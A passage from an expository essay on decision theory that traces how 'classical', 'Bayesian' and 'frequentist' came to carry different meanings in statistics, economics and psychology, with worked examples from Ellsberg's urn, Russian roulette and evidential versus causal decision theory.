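Another updating rule might make her pick black once she knows the ball is not yellow. But then she would break her plan in the version where yellow pays nothing, because there she prefers red. The two versions differ only in what a yellow ball pays, so once she has ruled yellow out, she faces the same choice in both. If she considers only what can still happen, she must abandon one of her plans. Allais's chooser had the same problem when she drew ticket 7. Both can give Machina's reply, that a chooser may carry out her original plan.

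The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider propose a different remedy, which allows only sets of priors that make plans and later choices always agree. Her set must then contain every combination of a possible probability of yellow with a possible probability of red given "not yellow". The first ranges from 0 to 2/3 and the second from 1/3 to 1. Some combinations give red a probability of 1/9 and others make it certain, so she is consistent over time only because she ignores her knowledge that exactly a third of the balls are red. With this larger set, "black or yellow" is worth 0 and "red or yellow" 1/3, so she no longer makes Ellsberg's second choice.

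The argument from free information shows that aversion to ambiguity can lead people to turn down free information, and Ellsberg's bettor can avoid this only by committing herself to a plan. Any prior would keep the merchant from doing the same, so the argument gives him no reason to choose one prior over another. By Gilboa's test, the question is whether people who choose as Ellsberg described would be embarrassed to find themselves turning down free information. Wu and colleagues come closest to answering this, since their students remained averse to ambiguity after a lesson that removed most of their aversion to compound lotteries. But the lesson covered only the arithmetic and did not show the students the plans they would fail to carry out.

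## How "classical" came to name both Bayesian and non-Bayesian theories

Economists who study ambiguity often use "classical" for the theory they depart from, in which a person averages over a single prior. Statisticians had long used the same word for methods that have no prior. In his 2024 reply to Lakens, Gelman used "classical rule" for the significance test, and contrasted it with a Bayesian calculation that he described as "standard decision theory from the 1940s through today". A reader who knows only the economists' usage would expect "classical" to refer to the Bayesian calculation instead.

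### Neyman's title

In 1937 Jerzy Neyman published his theory of confidence intervals, which he described in the title as based on "the Classical Theory of Probability". According to Fienberg, he used the word "classical" to distinguish his approach from that of Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist who treated probability as a reasonable degree of belief. Neyman meant the old calculus of equally likely cases, along with the rigorous versions that Émile Borel, Andrei Kolmogorov and others had since developed. The American statistician Samuel Wilks had written of "classical probability" in the same context a year earlier.

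"Classical" in Neyman's title described the probability theory he used; his method of estimation was new. To work out how often a confidence interval will contain an unknown number, Neyman needed only the probabilities of the data. A Bayesian uses the same calculus but also assigns probabilities to the unknown number, as Laplace did in 1774. Neyman's title described his mathematics accurately, but "classical" applied equally well to Laplace's. In Fienberg's view, Neyman in some senses "usurped the label".

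### "Bayesian" and "frequentist"

Statisticians writing in English still called the rival method inverse probability. Dennis Lindley, who began studying statistics in 1943 and later became a leading Bayesian, recalled that the term "Bayesian" "hardly existed" at the time. German had an adjective, but Kolmogorov, for one, used it only for Bayes' theorem. Wald's term "Bayes solution" came close to the modern usage, although he used priors only as mathematical tools.

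The earliest printed uses of "Bayesian" that Fienberg found are by Ronald Fisher, an opponent of Bayesian methods, in introductions he wrote in 1950 for a volume of his collected papers. There he distinguished "the Bayesian probability a posteriori" from his own "fiducial" probability, an attempt to get probabilities for an unknown quantity from the data without a prior. A year later Savage, reviewing Wald's book, used "unBayesian" for statistical theory that deals with uncertainty when probability does not apply to the unknown states of the world.

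At that time, the non-Bayesian methods were the modern ones. The mathematician William Feller wrote in his 1950 textbook that "metaphysical applications" had somewhat discredited Bayes' rule, and that the modern method of tests and estimation was "less intuitive but more realistic". *Bayesian issues in the 1950s* (Stigler, 2024) describes Bayesian statistics in that decade as suffering from benign neglect.

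Savage did not use the word "Bayesian" in his 1954 book, and he referred to Bayes only once, in connection with the theorem. He later said that at the time he was "not yet a personalistic Bayesian". Robert Schlaifer used the label with approval in a 1959 textbook for business students, and he and Raiffa used it throughout their 1961 book. Within about ten years, supporters of the approach had adopted a word that Fisher had used to distance himself from it.

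The philosopher Ernest Nagel used "frequentist" in a 1936 statistics journal article about the meaning of probability. The word became a common name for statistical methods only in the 1950s, after "Bayesian" had caught on. Bayesians were the ones who used it, for methods other than their own.

Fienberg searched an archive of journals and found that "classical inference" and "classical statistics" came into fashion in the 1950s and 1960s, especially among Bayesians writing about Neyman and Pearson's school. He considers this usage an oxymoron because Bayesian methods, which descend from inverse probability, are older and have a better claim to the name. Opponents of the Bayesians agreed that Bayesian methods were older. In a 1962 discussion of the likelihood principle, the statistician Irwin Bross complained of Bayesians "who would like to turn the clock back 150 years".

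"Classical" can mean the oldest approach or the established one. Laplace's method was older, but a student in 1955 learned Neyman's, and the Bayesians who wanted to change the curriculum probably meant "classical" in the second sense. Fienberg is right about the chronology, but calling non-Bayesian statistics "classical" is clear enough among statisticians, since both sides came to accept it. Le Cam, a critic of Bayesianism, wrote in 1977 of the well-known success of "the classical theory of statistics" in the design of experiments. Lecture slides from UC Berkeley describe frequentist hypothesis testing as what one learns in "classical statistics classes".

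### What "Bayesian" covered in 1958

The new name varied in meaning. In 1958 the British statistician Jack Good defined a "neo-Bayesian" philosophy as one that uses inverse probabilities, "with or without utilities". It did not require equal priors, and it emphasised probability judgements expressed as inequalities. Suppose the owner of the possibly faulty machine will say only that the probability of a fault is between 0.1 and 0.3. She can still be a neo-Bayesian by Good's definition, and she can still decide, because following the test is the best rule for every probability in that range. Savage's postulates would require her to have a single probability. Gilboa notes that in decision theory and game theory the Bayesian approach has come to include maximising expected utility, which Good had made optional.

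Some critics attacked a position that the Bayesians did not hold. In February 1958 the philosopher Karl Popper published what he called the paradox of ideal evidence. Someone who knows nothing about a penny gives heads a probability of one half, and still does after learning that a million tosses came out almost exactly even. Popper concluded that, according to the subjective theory, the tosses were irrelevant.

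Savage replied by letter that the probability of two heads in a row distinguishes the two states of opinion, just as it distinguishes a fair coin from one of unknown bias. If she starts by spreading her belief evenly over every possible bias, her probability of two heads is 1/3, and after the million tosses it is almost exactly 1/4. As Stigler explains, Popper looked only at the average of her distribution, while the evidence had greatly narrowed the distribution around that average. Popper reprinted the paradox essentially unchanged in 1959.

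### Classic and current utility

In economics, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory was at first the new one. In 1954, seven years before his urn paper, Ellsberg published "Classic and Current Notions of 'Measurable Utility'". The classic notion came from nineteenth-century economists such as William Stanley Jevons and Alfred Marshall, who took utility to be an amount of satisfaction, and the current notion was von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Moscati and Zappia, in *Between Worlds*, credit Ellsberg with clarifying the particular sense in which this newer utility is measurable.

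The two notions can assign different utilities to the same amount of money for the same person. The woman gets 0.36 times as much pleasure from 40 dollars as from 100, but likes 40 dollars as much as a 0.6 chance of 100. If 100 dollars has utility 1, the classic utility of 40 dollars is 0.36 and the current one is 0.6. An economist of 1954 who read that "classical utility theory" recommends averaging would have objected that Marshall's measure of satisfaction differs from von Neumann's index of choices, and that only averages of the second are sure to match the woman's preferences.

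Expected utility soon became the standard view. Zappia, in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, traces its place in mainstream economics to the birth of game theory in the mid-1940s, and credits Savage with showing why people should act as though their beliefs were personal probabilities. Mongin and Baccelli observe that those who assess the theory as an account of rationality generally focus on Savage's version but often also consider von Neumann and Morgenstern's. After rival theories appeared, "classical" came to refer to both versions, although only Savage's derives the probabilities.

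### Rivals in psychology and economics

Psychologists had their own reason to call expected utility classical, because they had spent decades measuring people's decisions against it. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) collected work on "naturalistic" decision making, which studies how people decide in realistic settings, often under time pressure and with shifting goals. In one chapter, Lee Roy Beach and Raanan Lipshitz argued that classical decision theory is an inappropriate standard for evaluating and aiding most human decisions. In their view, nearly forty years of research on human error rested on the assumption that it was the right standard.

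Their classical theory describes the choices of an all-knowing Economic Man with unlimited powers of calculation. This description only partly fits Savage's ideal person. She never makes a logical mistake, but she isn't all-knowing, since she would have no use for a probability if she knew whether the sixth egg was rotten. Their objection to unlimited powers of calculation is stronger, because advice that nobody can follow in the time available is poor advice.

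Jessica Hullman has defended the theory against this kind of criticism. She treats the ideal decision-maker as an upper limit on performance, and argues that anyone who evaluates decisions assumes some decision problem, whether or not they write it down. That is a good answer to someone who wants to judge decisions without any standard, but it does not show that the same standard helps a person in the middle of an emergency. Hullman also avoids the ambiguous word "classical", calling the general framework statistical decision theory and the version with a prior its "Bayesian variant".

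Others have contrasted expected utility with theories in which preferences form during the decision. The blog post *Coupling preferences and decision-processes* gives the example of a fax machine, which is useless to a buyer whose contacts do not have one. The post concludes that it makes no sense to treat her preferences as coming before the decision process, because she will wait to see what the others buy. An expected utility theorist can answer that her preferences over outcomes never changed. She always preferred having a fax machine when ten of her contacts have one to having one when none do, and by waiting she learns which of these she would get.

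Work on causal models contrasts "classical" with "causal". *Choosing with unknown causal information* (2019) calls both von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem classical, and describes classical decision making as non-causal. It sets aside Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory and Gilboa's case-based theory because they defy "the *classical* notion of rationality". Philosophers who study people with imprecise beliefs sometimes write of the "classical Bayesian" theory, a phrase that a statistician in 1965 would have considered contradictory.

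Even statisticians use "classical" this way when they turn from inference to decisions. *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment* (2022) calls for developing "classical decision theory" into something more practical, building on loss functions and Bayesian uncertainty. In the 2013 model that combined Wald's set of probability models with Savage's prior, "classical" refers to the given set of models, but the decision-maker still averages over a prior.

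### Both senses in one paragraph

In *Russian roulette*, a paper on medical decisions, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025) remark that von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework, "confusingly, is often called classical decision theory although it is fully Bayesian". A few lines earlier, they use "classical statistical theory" for non-Bayesian theory.

Gelman and Mikhaeil's paper is about an alternative to classical utility that counts what would have happened as well as what does. A doctor who takes "first do no harm" seriously might say that killing a patient is twice as bad as saving one is good. The paper applies this rule to a choice between two games of Russian roulette, the current one with a 1/6 chance of death and a new one with a 1/7 chance. If the games are independent and each has a fixed but unknown result for the player, there are four possibilities.

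| Result in the current game | Result in the new game | Probability | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | Lives | 30/42 | 0 |
| Dies | Dies | 1/42 | 0 |
| Dies | Lives | 6/42 | +½ |
| Lives | Dies | 5/42 | −1 |

The expected value of switching is ½ × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so under the rule the player should stay with the more dangerous game. If her utility depends only on whether she lives, she should switch, since her chance of surviving is 6/7 in the new game and 5/6 in the old one.

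The authors can keep the doctor's rule if they average over the spin of the cylinder before applying it. The player's chance of surviving is then 5/6 in one game and 6/7 in the other, and switching is worth ½ × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84. They think averaging first is right for a gun but not always for a drug. Suppose one snakebite antidote fails in the one-sixth of people with a certain gene, and another fails in a different one-seventh. Some patients would die because of a switch from the first to the second, and a doctor might reasonably give their deaths extra weight.

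Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory treats uncertainty about the gun and uncertainty about the patient the same way, because it averages over both. Gelman and Mikhaeil call this "fully Bayesian" because a frequentist would average over the data but not over a fixed parameter. Their remark is correct about averaging, but it does not address where the probabilities come from.

Gelman and Mikhaeil's sense of "classical" also excludes any utility that penalises uncertainty at each stage of a gamble. Suppose uncertainty cuts the value of a lottery by 10 per cent, and winning 100 dollars has utility 1. A 0.6 chance of 100 dollars is then worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Another lottery gives 100 dollars with probability 0.5, and otherwise a second lottery with a 0.2 chance of 100 dollars. Its total chance of winning is also 0.6, but it is worth only 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.531, because the 10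 per cent cut applies twice to the value of the second lottery.

A Bayesian statistician may call minimax regret classical, because the machine's owner who uses it has no prior. But her regret is not a classical utility in Gelman and Mikhaeil's sense, because it depends on what the other act would have cost. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) provides axioms for utilities that depend on unrealised outcomes, and identifies the additional axiom that reduces them to standard utilities. In a May 2026 blog post discussing the paper, Gelman wrote that he still did not see the appeal of such utilities, or of regret.

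### The uses side by side

| Field | What "classical" names | What it is contrasted with | Does it average over a prior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of probability | Laplace's counting of equally possible cases | Frequencies, degrees of belief | Laplace did, over causes |
| Statistical inference | Significance tests and confidence intervals | Bayesian inference | No |
| Statistics, on decisions | Loss functions with Bayesian uncertainty | Decisions that leave uncertainty out | Yes |
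| Economics in 1954 | Utility as an amount of satisfaction | Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility | No, it needs no probabilities |
| Economics of ambiguity | Savage's expected utility | Maxmin, the smooth model | Yes |
| Psychology since 1993 | Expected utility as a standard for real decisions | Naturalistic decision making | Yes, when the odds are unknown |
| Causal models | The 1944 theorem and Savage's | Causal decision theory, prospect theory | Savage's does, the 1944 theorem takes the odds as given |
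| Medical decision rules | Utility that depends only on what happens | Utility that also counts what would have happened | Yes |

### Bayesian and evidential decision theory

"Bayesian" causes similar confusion. *Bayesian Decision Theory*, an entry in the wiki of the online rationality forum LessWrong, describes Bayesian decision theory as "another name for Evidential Decision Theory". The entry also calls frequentist inference "the classical probability interpretation", a name philosophers usually give to Laplace's interpretation.

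Evidential decision theory, which Richard Jeffrey developed in the 1960s, is one kind of Bayesian theory. It differs from Savage's in the probabilities that go with each option a. Savage uses the same probabilities for the states s whatever a person does, while the evidential theory uses their probabilities given that she chooses a:

Savage: U(a) = Σs P(s) × u(a, s)

Evidential: V(a) = Σs P(s | a) × u(a, s)

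The formulas agree when the choice is no evidence about the state, as with the ice-cream vendor's order and the weather. They can differ when the choice is evidence. Suppose a gene gives people a taste for coffee and also causes an illness, while coffee itself is harmless. Of the people who drink coffee, 20 per cent get the illness, compared with 10 per cent of those who don't. A woman who does not know whether she has the gene values the coffee at 1 and the illness at −100.

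On the evidential calculation, drinking coffee is worth 1 − 0.2 × 100 = −19 and abstaining is worth −0.1 × 100 = −10, so she should abstain. A causal decision theorist objects that abstaining cannot change her genes. If her probability of getting the illness is p, drinking is worth 1 − 100p and abstaining is worth −100p, so she should drink the coffee whatever p is. Savage's formula also favors drinking if the states are having the gene and not having it. Defenders of the evidential theory reply that she can usually notice her own craving, and once she has, her choice gives no further evidence about the gene.

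Causal and evidential decision theorists can both have degrees of belief about everything, update them by Bayes' rule and maximise an expected utility. The wiki's opening definition, a decision theory "informed by Bayesian probability", fits both. The names "Bayesian" and "evidential" may have merged because an evidential theorist conditions on her own act as she would on any other evidence. But equating Bayesian with evidential decision theory wrongly implies that causal decision theorists are not Bayesians.

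### A sentence with two readings

An economist given a probability of 0.2 for a fault would accept the sentence "Under classical decision theory, following the test costs the machine's owner 6.4 on average." A statistician who learned "classical" as the opposite of "Bayesian" would say that no such average exists. To her, following the test costs 28 on average if the machine is faulty and 1 if it is sound, and she has no justification for combining the two.

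To find out which reading is right, a reader can first check what the writer contrasts with "classical". If it is ambiguity models or naturalistic decision making, the economist's reading is probably right, and if it is Bayesian inference, the statistician's probably is. The reader can then check what the calculation averages over, since the 6.4 is averaged over the state of the machine and the 28 and the 1 are not.

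It also matters where the 0.2 comes from. Theory and Practice's *Statistical decision theory* gives the formula for this kind of average and notes that a Bayesian regards the weights as beliefs held before the data, while a frequentist treats them as merely a function with no such interpretation. Psychologists' initials are more informative here than "classical". They write SEU, for subjective expected utility, when the probabilities are a person's own, and EU when they consider them objective. The 6.4 is an SEU if the 0.2 is the owner's own guess. If the maker's records show that one machine in five leaves the factory with the fault, and she has no other information about hers, it is an EU that even a frequentist can compute.
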